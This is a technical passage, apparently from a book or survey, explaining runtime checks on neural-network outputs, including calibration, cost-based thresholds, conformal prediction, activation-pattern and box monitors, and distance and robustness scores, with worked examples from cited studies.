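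A check needs confidence to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The constant network scores 0.5, no better than chance. A network that gives a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.5 whenever it is wrong has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.55 would catch every error. But if 90 percent of its outputs are right, its ECE is 0.41.

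Recalibration fixes the second network but not the first. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence depends only on the margin divided by T. A threshold of 0.95 before scaling therefore rejects the same inputs as one of about 0.81 after scaling with T = 2. With more classes, the ranking can change somewhat. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes the limit in general terms, stating that temperature scaling redistributes probability but cannot separate right from wrong answers if the scores don't already do so.

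In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks for medical images, recalibration reduced the ECE by 54 to 77 percent but barely changed the AUROC, which here measures how well a network tells diagnoses apart. On corrupted skin images, two networks still separated the diagnoses well, although their ECE had risen by about 0.1.

### Setting the threshold from costs

What calibration does provide is a way to choose the threshold. Suppose that acting on a wrong output costs 100, using the fallback costs 2, and acting on a right output costs nothing. If the output has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs 100 · (1 − p) on average. This is less than 2 only if p is above 0.98, so the check should pass outputs with confidence above 0.98 and reject the rest. In general,

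threshold = 1 − (cost of the fallback) / (cost of an error).

The next table applies this threshold to three perfectly calibrated sources of confidence for a network that is right on 90 percent of inputs. Acting on every output would give an average loss of 10 per input.

| Confidence | Pass rate | Average cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every input | 0% | 2.0 |
| 0.99 on 80% of inputs, 0.54 on the rest | 80% | 1.2 |
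| 1 when right, 0 when wrong | 90% | 0.2 |

Calibration makes the threshold correct in all three cases, and the ranking determines how much the check is worth.

The rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If mistaking a road for a runway is worse than the reverse, the system has to multiply each class's probability by the harm of the corresponding error, so every class's probability must be calibrated, not only the highest.

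Thresholding also requires confidence to be accurate near 0.98, whereas the ECE averages over all confidence levels. If outputs with a stated confidence of 0.98 are right only 95 percent of the time, acting on them gives an average loss of 5, more than twice that of the fallback. This fault is hard to detect in a small test. With a true error rate of 5 percent, a sample of 100 outputs has a 12 percent chance of containing two errors or fewer, which would be consistent with the stated 98 percent accuracy. With 1,000 outputs above the threshold, an observed error rate of 2 percent or less would be practically impossible.

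### Selective classification

A designer can also choose the threshold without calibrating anything. A selective classifier may withhold its output. Its pass rate is called coverage, and the error rate among outputs that pass is called selective risk. The runway monitor described earlier had a pass rate of 89.4 percent and a selective risk of 18.1 percent on clean images. Raising the threshold lowers the pass rate and, if the ranking is good, the selective risk as well. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

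The area under this curve measures how well confidence ranks correct outputs above errors, and a smaller area is better. If one of ten outputs is an error and it has the lowest confidence, the risk is zero until the last output passes, when it becomes 10 percent. The average over the ten possible pass rates is then 1 percent. If the error has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and the average is 29 percent. Even a perfect ranking leaves some area, because a threshold that passes everything also passes the errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a study of classifier failures under shift, subtracts this minimum to compare networks of different accuracy.

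Developers use the curve to pick the lowest threshold that keeps the risk below a target on labelled images, then check that threshold on fresh ones. If 149 fresh outputs pass the threshold and all are correct, the selective risk is below 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. If even one is wrong, developers need a longer test. The result, like calibration, holds only for inputs from the same distribution.

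### Predicted variance for regression

A regression network has no class probabilities, but it can learn to output a variance σ² alongside its estimate μ. During training, the loss for an example with true value y is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a large σ. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on inputs of that kind.

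If errors follow a normal distribution, the system can convert σ into a probability of being right. Suppose an estimate of distance from the centre line counts as correct if it is within 1 metre. With σ = 0.4 metres, the tolerance is 2.5 standard deviations and the probability is 0.988, so the output passes the threshold of 0.98. With σ = 0.5 metres, the probability is 0.954 and the output fails. This method requires one extra output at runtime. The counterpart of temperature scaling multiplies every σ by the same constant, fitted on labelled examples.

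Predicted variance can fail badly under shift. Ziomek and colleagues trained a network on UTK-Face, a data set of face photographs labelled by age. The average of the loss above (plus a constant) rose from 0.39 on clean photographs to 8.36 on corrupted ones. If the predicted variances had stayed the same, a rise of 8 would mean that typical errors had grown to about four times the stated σ. Rescaling σ by a constant lowered the loss only to 7.63. Letting σ grow with the distance of the network's internal values from those in training lowered it to 2.12, and TrustMix lowered it to 1.57.

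### Split conformal prediction

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, object that temperature scaling still leaves the designer to find a threshold that ensures a small error rate. Conformal prediction starts from the error rate. It outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, for any network and any distribution of inputs. In the split version, developers set some labelled examples aside for calibration. With 999 of them and an error rate of 5 percent, the procedure is:

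1. For each calibration image, compute a score that is high when the right label looks strange to the network. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax probability of the right label.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest, called q.
3. In operation, compute the score of every possible label for the new image and put each label with a score of at most q into the set.

The pointwise check passes if the set holds exactly one label. If q is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. An image with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 then gets one label and passes, while an image with 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 gets two and fails.

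The number 950 comes from a counting argument. The new image's score, computed with its unknown right label, and the other 999 scores make 1,000. If the new image is of the same kind as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it is among the 950 smallest with probability 950/1,000. In that case it is at most q and the set contains the right label. For k calibration examples and error rate δ, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rank as (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If this exceeds k, the set has to contain every label. To avoid this, an error rate of 5 percent needs at least 19 calibration examples, and one in a million needs at least 999,999.

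For an accurate network, this check is just a confidence threshold whose value comes from conformal prediction. If q is 0.4, a label needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set, and two labels can't both have that. Every set then has one label or none, so the check passes whenever the confidence is at least 0.6.

In regression, the simplest score is the size of the error, and the prediction set is the interval μ ± q. Since q is the same for every input, the width of the interval can't show which outputs to reject. Dividing the error by the predicted σ gives the interval μ ± qσ, whose width varies with the input, and the check passes if qσ is within the tolerance.

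### What the 95 percent refers to

The coverage guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but not necessarily over those that pass the check. At 95 percent coverage, about 50 of 1,000 inputs have prediction sets that miss the right label, and all 50 sets may contain a single wrong label and so pass. If 500 inputs pass in total, up to about 10 percent of the passed outputs could be wrong.

The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each kind of input. Suppose 90 percent of images are taken in daylight and 10 percent at dusk, and the prediction sets contain the right label for 99 percent of the daylight images but 59 percent of the dusk images. The overall rate is 95 percent, which meets the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues stress that the guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration examples. With 999 examples, the true rate for one calibration set typically falls between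 about 93.6 and 96.4 percent.

A controller would need a 95 percent probability that the set contains the correct label for the current image. Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, and later Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If no exact image ever recurs, the calibration data contain nothing at a given image x. A second world could differ only in that every image in a tiny region around x shows, say, a field. If the region is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same set. A guarantee that holds in every possible world also holds in the second one, so the set at x must include "field" with probability 95 percent. The same is true of every other label, so for a network that recognises 43 traffic signs, the average set would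 have to contain about 41 of them.

Weaker guarantees are possible. Developers can calibrate separately for groups they name in advance, such as day and dusk, if they have enough examples of each. To cover every group that makes up at least a tenth of inputs, they can lower the overall error rate from 5 to 0.5 percent. Then even if all the errors fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 5 percent. With 999 examples, this means using the 995th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 950th, which makes the sets larger. Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

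### Exchangeability and shift

The counting argument assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but frames from a single drive do not, because they resemble each other more than they resemble images from other drives. Even if the error rate is right over many drives, the errors may occur in one long run, for example at dusk.

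The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) sets conformal thresholds on clean ImageNet images and applies them to corrupted ones. The table shows some of the results, with corruption severity rated from 1 to 5.

| Corruption | Severity | Sets with the right label | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% |
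| Defocus blur | 3 | 50.0% | 26.8% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% |

Empty sets give some protection, because a check that requires exactly one label rejects them. At the strongest contrast change, this check would reject at least three quarters of the images. But 24.3 percent of the sets still contain a label, and at most 5.3 percent of all sets contain the right one, so at least 78 percent of the non-empty sets lack the right label.

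Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the threshold during operation. Instead of a fixed error rate α, it uses a working rate α_t that changes after each step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.00475, which makes later sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen hits balance one miss, so the long-run share of misses has to approach 5 percent however the inputs change. After an hour at ten steps per second it is within about half a percentage point.

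Adaptive inference needs the correct answer after every step, which a perception network in operation doesn't get. It suits predictions that the system can soon verify, such as where another car will be in one second. Its guarantee is also an average over time, so it allows a burst of misses when conditions change, followed by a period of very large sets.

### Conformal checks in control systems

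Boursinos and Koutsoukos wanted a conformal check fast enough for a vehicle. Their best-known type of score is based on similar training examples. Comparing whole images to find these is slow, and pixel distances reflect little of the images' content, so they compared embeddings instead, here the 128 values in the network's second-to-last layer. For each candidate label, the score is how many of the 15 nearest training images have a different label.

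The test used German traffic signs in 43 classes and a small network that classified 96.5 percent of test images correctly. The error rate was set to 1 percent. "Missed" means the prediction set did not contain the correct label. The times are averages on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

| Score | Missed | More than one label | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 neighbours, embeddings | 1.1% | 3.5% | 6.9 ms | 71.5 MB |
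| 15 neighbours, raw pixels | 0% | 100% | 81.1 ms | 836.2 MB |
| Softmax margin | 0.9% | 7.1% | 7.0 ms | 40.7 MB |

On raw pixels, the check passed no images. On embeddings, it rejected few images and took no longer than computing the softmax score, which suggests that the forward pass took most of the 7 milliseconds. The single label comes from the neighbours and may differ from the network's prediction, so a designer should also require the two to agree.

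For one picture of a left-turn sign, the prediction set shrank as the error rate rose. It contained four labels below 0.3 percent, two between 0.3 and 1.8 percent, and only "turn left" above 1.8 percent.

The same method did poorly on a robot that follows a wall using 24 ultrasound sensors and chooses among four movements. The network was right on 86.8 percent of test cases. At an error rate of 1 percent, 63 percent of the sets had more than one label. With a score that uses only the average embedding of each class, 93.9 percent did. These sets left out the correct label only 0.9 percent of the time, within the 1 percent target, but at most 6.1 percent of inputs passed, so up to 15 percent of the passed outputs could have been wrong. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also tried raising the error rate until no set on the validation data had several labels. With 15 neighbours, the robot data required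 an error rate of 14 percent, and the sets then left out the correct label on 16.5 percent of test cases.

*Neural Predictive Monitoring*, by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, uses conformal scores without fixing an error rate. Their network predicts whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a given time. For each of the two answers, they compute a p-value, roughly the share of calibration examples at least as unusual as the new input paired with that answer. They treat a prediction as trustworthy if the chosen answer has a high p-value, meaning the input resembles the calibration data, and the other answer has a low one. They learn a threshold for each p-value from errors on the calibration examples.

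In five case studies totalling 50,000 samples, the check missed an average of 1.4 out of 49.4 errors and took about a millisecond per prediction. However, it rejected 3.5 to 9.9 percent of predictions when far fewer than 1 percent were wrong, so nearly all rejections were false alarms. Retraining with extra examples from the uncertain regions reduced the rejection rate to 0.5 to 2.7 percent.

Lindemann and colleagues extend the idea from pointwise checks to whole trajectories. A network predicts the system's path over the next few seconds, and the monitor calculates the margin by which that path satisfies a safety rule. Calibration runs show how much such predictions overestimate the margin. If the predicted path stays 12 metres from an obstacle and the 950th smallest of 999 overestimates is 5 metres, the real distance will be at least 7 metres with 95 percent probability. They demonstrate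 the method on simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

### Combining calibrated monitors

A safety proof for a controller usually depends on several assumptions, each of which may need its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes how to combine the monitors' outputs into one probability. Developers first prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and they calibrate each monitor separately with Platt scaling, a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling. At runtime the system multiplies the calibrated probabilities.

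Multiplying the probabilities of two assumptions gives the exact probability that both hold if the assumptions are independent. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. If the assumptions tend to fail together, the true probability can be as high as 0.8, and if they never fail together, it is 0.7.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the calibration error of the product. The bound is roughly the sum of the two monitors' worst errors at any confidence level, plus a term that grows with how much their outputs vary. It can be loose. In the first case study below, the worst errors were 0.157 and 0.322, so the bound was above 0.5, but the product's measured ECE was 0.087.

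That case study simulates a car with a weak engine that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps. The second simulates an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In both, one monitor estimates whether the vehicle's state is among those the proof covers, and the other tests whether recent measurements fit the model of the vehicle's motion. Both monitors use a history of measurements, so they are not pointwise, but the arithmetic for combining pointwise monitors would be the same. The table shows how well the scores predicted safety itself.

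| Score | Car: ECE | Car: AUROC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |

The product ranks safe situations above unsafe ones better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression did slightly better for the underwater vehicle, but fitting it requires simultaneous data from both monitors, whereas separate teams can develop the monitors that go into the product.

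For safety, too much confidence is worse than too little, so Ruchkin and colleagues also measured the largest amount by which the stated probability exceeded the true one in any bin. They then repeated the calibration with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product's largest overestimate fell from 0.18 to below zero, but the ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the largest overestimate stayed at about 0.18. The motion monitor had become more conservative on average but less conservative where its confidence was above 0.9, which is where a threshold such as 0.98 lies.

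## Checks on the network's internal activations

Softmax confidence uses only the class scores, the last few numbers a forward pass produces. The network first computes thousands of intermediate values, called activations, which a check can read without running the network again. Most checks of this type compare a new input's activations with those recorded for training images, and fail the input if they differ too much. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box* that training does not teach a network to lower its confidence on new kinds of objects, so confidence alone may not reveal them.

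These checks usually read a layer close to the output. They rely on values there being similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes, which is truer of some networks than others.

### Which neurons are on

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a check that records only whether each neuron is on, meaning its value after the ReLU is above zero. A layer of 40 neurons gives a pattern of 40 ones and zeros. After training, developers run the network on the training images again and store, for each class, the patterns of the images it classified correctly. In operation, the check looks for the new image's pattern among those stored for the predicted class.

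The check also accepts patterns within a small Hamming distance of a stored one, because 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns and requiring an exact match would be too strict. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If the only stored pattern is 001, a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and a distance of 2, the check accepts 821 patterns for each stored one, including the stored pattern itself.

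Their first test used a network that misclassified 1.19 percent of MNIST digits. The table converts their percentages into counts per 10,000 images, 119 of which the network misclassified.

| Allowed distance | Rejected | Errors caught | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the check rejects very few images and nearly a third of its rejections are real errors. Rejecting 60 images at random would catch about one error, so the patterns are informative. But at this setting the check misses 100 of the 119 errors. A designer who wants to catch most of them has to accept several hundred false alarms.

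A second test, on German traffic signs, monitored only the stop sign and the 21 of 84 neurons that most influenced its score. Raising the distance from 0 to 3 cut rejections from 32.9 to 4.6 percent of images, and the share of rejected images that the network had misclassified rose from 10 to 55 percent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 240 images, in which case the 55 percent would be 6 misclassified images out of 11 rejected.

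Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact flow chart that tests one neuron at a time. A lookup tests each neuron at most once, however many patterns the diagram contains. Building the diagram is harder. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons, and Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, mention a layer of 84 neurons that exhausted 8 gigabytes of memory. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a simpler method without a diagram. It compares a pattern with every stored one, using an XOR operation to mark the positions where the two differ and then counting the marks. Although the check must go through all the stored patterns, each comparison takes only a few processor instructions.

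If an input fails this check, its pattern is certain to be farther than the allowed distance from every stored pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes the check easier to certify than a statistical one. But the network's output can be right for an unfamiliar pattern and wrong for a familiar one. The patterns also discard a lot of information, since a neuron counts as on whether its value is 0.01 or 50.

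### Ranges of values

Henzinger and colleagues store, for each class, the smallest and largest value that each neuron took on correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box, and the check passes an input if the neuron values it produces lie inside a box of the predicted class.

Their example watches a layer with two neurons. Four training images of one class, here called A, give the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for A therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Five images of class B give a box from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. Suppose the network predicts A for a new image:

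- If the image's values are (0.45, 0.50), they lie in A's box and the check passes.
- If they are (0.20, 0.40), they lie in neither box and the check fails.
- If they are (0.02, 0.30), the check also fails, because they lie in the box for B and the network predicted A.

For each neuron, a box stores two numbers and needs at most two comparisons, so this method can handle much larger layers than a decision diagram. It also works with any activation function.

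In exact arithmetic, every image used to build the boxes passes the check. But the edges of a box are exact values from training images, so a processor that rounds differently could push one of those images outside. Widening the boxes slightly prevents this and also removes false alarms from new images that fall just outside. When a familiar kind of image falls far outside, Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the training data were insufficient. They prove that the check never rejects a correct output if no further image of the known classes could enlarge the boxes, but no finite test can establish that this condition holds.

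Passing a box check guarantees only that each neuron's value is within a range seen before, which can be a weak condition. The runway monitor by Dario and colleagues is a box check, and it missed most errors under strong pixel noise.

### Splitting the boxes

One box per class often contains a lot of empty space. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the network correctly classified four training images as class 1, two with values near (0.1, 0.1) and two with values near (0.7, 0.7). It also misclassified two images of class 2 as class 1, with values near (0.3, 0.3). A single box around the four correct images runs from about 0.08 to 0.79 for the first neuron and from 0.06 to 0.71 for the second, so it also contains both mistakes.

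Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by grouping the training values into clusters and building a box around each cluster. The example then has two small boxes, and the mistakes fall between them. A new image with the values (0.58, 0.56) would pass the check with one box but fail it with two.

Wu and colleagues add boxes for the training images that the network misclassified. An input passes if it lies only in a box of correct outputs, is marked "uncertain" if it lies in both types of box, and fails otherwise. Many uncertain results mean that either the boxes are too large or the layer doesn't separate right from wrong outputs.

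They also measure how much empty space the splitting removes. The "resolution" in their title refers to a grid that divides the large box into equal cells. In another example, with five training images, the grid has 5 × 5 cells. Two small boxes touch 7 of them, so they cover 28 percent of the large box. A designer can keep splitting until this share stops falling much.

A monitor's errors depend on how finely its boxes are split. Wu and colleagues tested monitors for a network trained on MNIST digits, using 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which the monitors should reject. With large boxes, the monitors rejected very few digits but passed many clothing pictures. Splitting the boxes let them reject far more clothing. For most digits, false alarms began to rise only at the finest settings, where a box may contain a single training image. Splitting made no difference for the digits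 3, 5, 6 and 9, so Wu and colleagues recommend choosing the setting separately for each class.

The choice of layer also affects how well the check works. The output layer worked best on MNIST, but the fourth layer from the end usually did better on a network that classifies clothing. Wu and colleagues found no rule for predicting the best layer, so a team has to test several.

### Allowing for small disturbances

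With large boxes or large Hamming distances, a monitor raises fewer false alarms because it accepts everything near the recorded values, including values that no similar image would produce. The monitor in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) instead accepts the values that, by calculation, a slightly altered training image could produce.

The calculation uses interval bound propagation, the same method that gives fast robustness certificates. If the small network used earlier, with neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has (1, 0.5) as its only training input, an ordinary box monitor stores the single point (1.5, 0.5). If x₁ and x₂ may each change by up to 0.1, the first neuron ranges from 1.3 to 1.7 and the second from 0.3 to 0.7, so the robust monitor stores that box. The new input (1.05, 0.45) gives the values (1.5, 0.6), which fail the ordinary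 check but pass the robust one. For on-off patterns, the robust monitor marks any neuron that the disturbance could switch as "don't care" and accepts either state.

All of this happens before deployment, so the check takes no longer at runtime. The check is guaranteed not to raise an alarm for any input within the chosen distance of a training image. This limits false alarms but not missed errors, and unlike a certificate of local robustness, it guarantees nothing about the network's prediction.

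Cheng developed the method after a monitor on a laboratory race track raised too many false alarms. The network there produced steering waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised an alarm on 0.62 percent of images taken in normal conditions, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125 percent. At ten images per second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the robust monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms because they hardly ever raised an alarm.

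Cheng also describes monitors that store two bits per neuron, which divide its values into four intervals. These monitors record more detail, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* notes that Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart two values are. For example, the codes 01 and 10 stand for neighbouring intervals but differ in two bits, while 01 and 11 differ in one bit but have another interval between them.

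### Rules learned from errors

The checks described so far mainly learn what familiar inputs look like. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) instead learns rules that use neuron activations to predict whether an output has a chosen property, such as being wrong. The method runs the network on a set of inputs and records which neurons in a layer are on and whether each output has the property. A standard algorithm then uses these records to build a decision tree, which tests one neuron at a time until it can predict whether the output has the property. Each path through the tree that ends in a prediction that it does is a rule.

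If the property concerns only the network's output, such as "the label is runway", a solver can try to prove that the rule holds for every possible input. It can't prove a rule about errors this way, because whether an output is wrong depends on the aircraft's real position, which is not part of the network.

The TaxiNet study by Păsăreanu and colleagues used rules about errors as its runtime check. An output counted as wrong if it was off by more than 1 metre in distance or 5 degrees in heading. They mined the rules from 5,554 images with the tool *Prophecy*, using the 160 neurons in the network's last three hidden layers. These neurons use a smooth alternative to the ReLU, so the rules compare their values with thresholds. One rule consists of eight comparisons, including

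neuron 85 of the first layer ≤ −0.998 and neuron 50 of the second layer ≤ 3.31.

The rule matched 755 of the 5,554 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The system can evaluate such a rule during the forward pass, as soon as it has computed the neurons involved.

Păsăreanu and colleagues kept only rules that matched many images and applied them to 11,108 images. The rules rejected 1,983, or 17.9 percent. Among the images that passed, the average error was 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees, compared with 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees without the check. The check also lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway.

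They divided heading into three bands, and the network chose the wrong band for 3,333 images. The rules rejected 1,143 of these, about a third, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 595. The other 840 rejected images had the right heading band, but not all of them were false alarms, since the distance may have been wrong or the heading more than 5 degrees off. Rules that were right on every image in the mining set can still reject acceptable outputs on new images, and they missed 2,190 of the images with the wrong band.

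A small neural network can replace the decision tree. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues do this for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They train the network on whole attempts at a task, labelled as successes or failures, because a single movement is seldom clearly right or wrong. At each step, the network uses the model's internal features to update a failure score. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful attempts, which limits the share of successful attempts that cause an alarm but not the share of failures that the detector misses.

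A detector that reads features the robot policy has already computed adds little computation. With 4,096 inputs and 256 hidden neurons, it needs about a million multiplications per step, while a policy with seven billion parameters needs thousands of times as many. Collecting the training data is probably harder, because developers need recorded failures, which can be expensive on a real robot. The detector is also more than a pointwise check, because its score builds up over an attempt.

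### Distance and energy scores

A box bounds each neuron separately, so it ignores how the neurons' values vary together. Suppose that, for one class, two neurons each average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9. The values (0.6, 0.6) are then ordinary and (0.6, 0.4) very unusual, but a box from 0.3 to 0.7 for each neuron contains both.

The Mahalanobis distance separates them. If φ is the vector of activations, μ the average for a class and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the distance is

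√((φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlation between activations. In the example, it is 1.0 for (0.6, 0.6) and 4.5 for (0.6, 0.4). The check calculates the distance from the input's activations to each class average, usually with one covariance matrix for all classes, and fails the input if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold.

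This works best if the activations for each class form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on that shape. The method stores the activations of all training images and measures the distance from the new input's activations to the nearest stored ones, or to the tenth nearest to reduce the influence of one odd training image.

The energy score uses only the class scores z₁, …, zₘ:

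energy = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

A high energy means all the scores are low, which the check treats as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores because it depends only on the differences between them. The scores 4, 2 and 1 give the top class a confidence of 0.84, and so do 14, 12 and 11. Their energies are −4.2 and −14.2, so a threshold of −10 would reject the first input and pass the second.

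The table compares storage and computation for a layer of 512 neurons, ten classes and 50,000 training images. It assumes four bytes per number, three boxes per class and a rule as long as the TaxiNet example. A network with a final layer of this size might need half a billion multiplications for one forward pass.

| Check | Storage | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns, no diagram | 3.2 MB | comparison with about 5,000 patterns |
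| Boxes | 0.12 MB | up to 3,072 comparisons |
| One mined rule | 8 thresholds | 8 comparisons |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.1 MB | about 270,000 multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour | 102 MB | about 26 million multiplications |
| Energy | 1 threshold | 10 exponentials |

Even the nearest-neighbour search takes only about a twentieth as many multiplications as the forward pass, though it may need more memory than a small computer has. None of these scores guarantees anything about the current output. Developers have to choose the threshold from examples, so the false alarm rate can differ from the one they measured if the input distribution shifts.

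### Comparing new inputs with earlier ones

A check can also search the inputs that the system has already received in operation. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that raises an alarm when a new input is within ε of an earlier one but the network gave them different outputs. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its activations. The same method can compare decisions about people, for example to find two similar loan applicants who got different answers.

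An alarm proves that the network is not locally robust at the new input, because the earlier input is a counterexample. If ε is small enough that both images must show the same thing, at least one output is wrong, but the check can't determine which. The tool also returns the earlier inputs involved so that a person can examine them.

A pass is much weaker than a certificate, which covers every input in the ball around x. This check covers only the inputs in that ball that have already arrived, so the first input always passes. Gupta and colleagues prove that a network that is robust everywhere never triggers an alarm, but that the absence of alarms does not show that the network is robust. The check also misses any error that the network repeats on all similar inputs.

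If the check measures the distance between images by their pixels, it will rarely find an earlier image close enough to compare. Gupta and colleagues used an ε of 8/255 for small photographs, which is about a tenth of the distance between the two closest MNIST test images. On test sequences that included deliberately altered images, robustly trained networks caused about 80 percent fewer alarms than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, but only 8 percent fewer on CIFAR-100.

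Gupta and colleagues also tried measuring distance between embeddings from a separate network, so that two images count as similar if they show similar content. This adds the time of that network's forward pass. In most cases, stronger corruption of the images led to fewer alarms. They suspect that heavy corruption moves an image's embedding so far from the original that the two no longer count as similar. If so, the check becomes less sensitive as corruption increases.

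The search time depends on the size of the images and the length of the history. With 16 processor threads, a tree-based search took about 2 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 seconds on ImageNet, where it used 65 gigabytes of memory. Comparing the new image with every earlier one was faster in these tests because the histories had at most 20,000 images, but this comparison takes longer with every image added. A camera that takes ten 360-by-200-pixel colour images per second produces 7.8 billion pixel values in an hour, all of which a full comparison would then have to read for each new image. A vehicle would have to discard old images or compare short embeddings instead.

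## Which errors the checks catch and which they miss

No check can test directly whether an output is right. It tests something related, such as whether the label is stable, and catches an error only if that property is missing too. For a robustness check there are four cases:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | A runway in clear daylight, labelled "runway" throughout the ball. The check passes it. | An overturned truck whose white roof the network labels "sky" throughout the ball. The check passes it, a missed error. |
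| Fragile | A runway at dusk, labelled "runway", though slight noise would change the label to "road". The check rejects it, a false alarm. | A runway at dusk, labelled "road", though slight noise would change the label to "runway". The check rejects it and catches the error. |

A check on activations might catch the truck, because nothing like it was in the training data. But it might pass the dusk image mislabelled "road" if the training data included many dusk images. Requiring both checks to pass would catch both errors, but it would also reject every correct output that either check rejects.

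### Are robust outputs more often right?

Păsăreanu and colleagues hypothesised that a network is more likely to be right on inputs that pass a check. They tested this on TaxiNet, using rules mined from its activations rather than a robustness check. TaxiNet put the plane's distance from the centre line in the right band for 62 percent of all images and about 66 percent of those that passed. The gain was small when the plane was far to the left of the line, where errors are most dangerous. The network was right on only 101 of the 398 images of this kind. The rules rejected 68 of them, 67 of which the network had got wrong, but it was also wrong on 230 of the 330 that passed.

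Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis for robustness itself in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. They used an incomplete verifier to find a radius, in the maximum norm, within which the label provably stays the same. On an MNIST network with 98.62 percent accuracy, this radius averaged 0.0175 for ten correctly classified digits and 0.0064 for ten misclassified ones. They also drew 100 random digits from each group and counted how many had a radius below various thresholds. The table converts their percentages into counts per 10,000 digits, of which the network misclassifies 138.

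| Required radius | Errors caught | Missed errors | False alarms | Errors among outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 66 | 72 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.010 | 110 | 28 | 394 | 0.3% |
| 0.012 | 124 | 14 | 690 | 0.15% |
| 0.016 | 138 | 0 | 2,761 | 0% |

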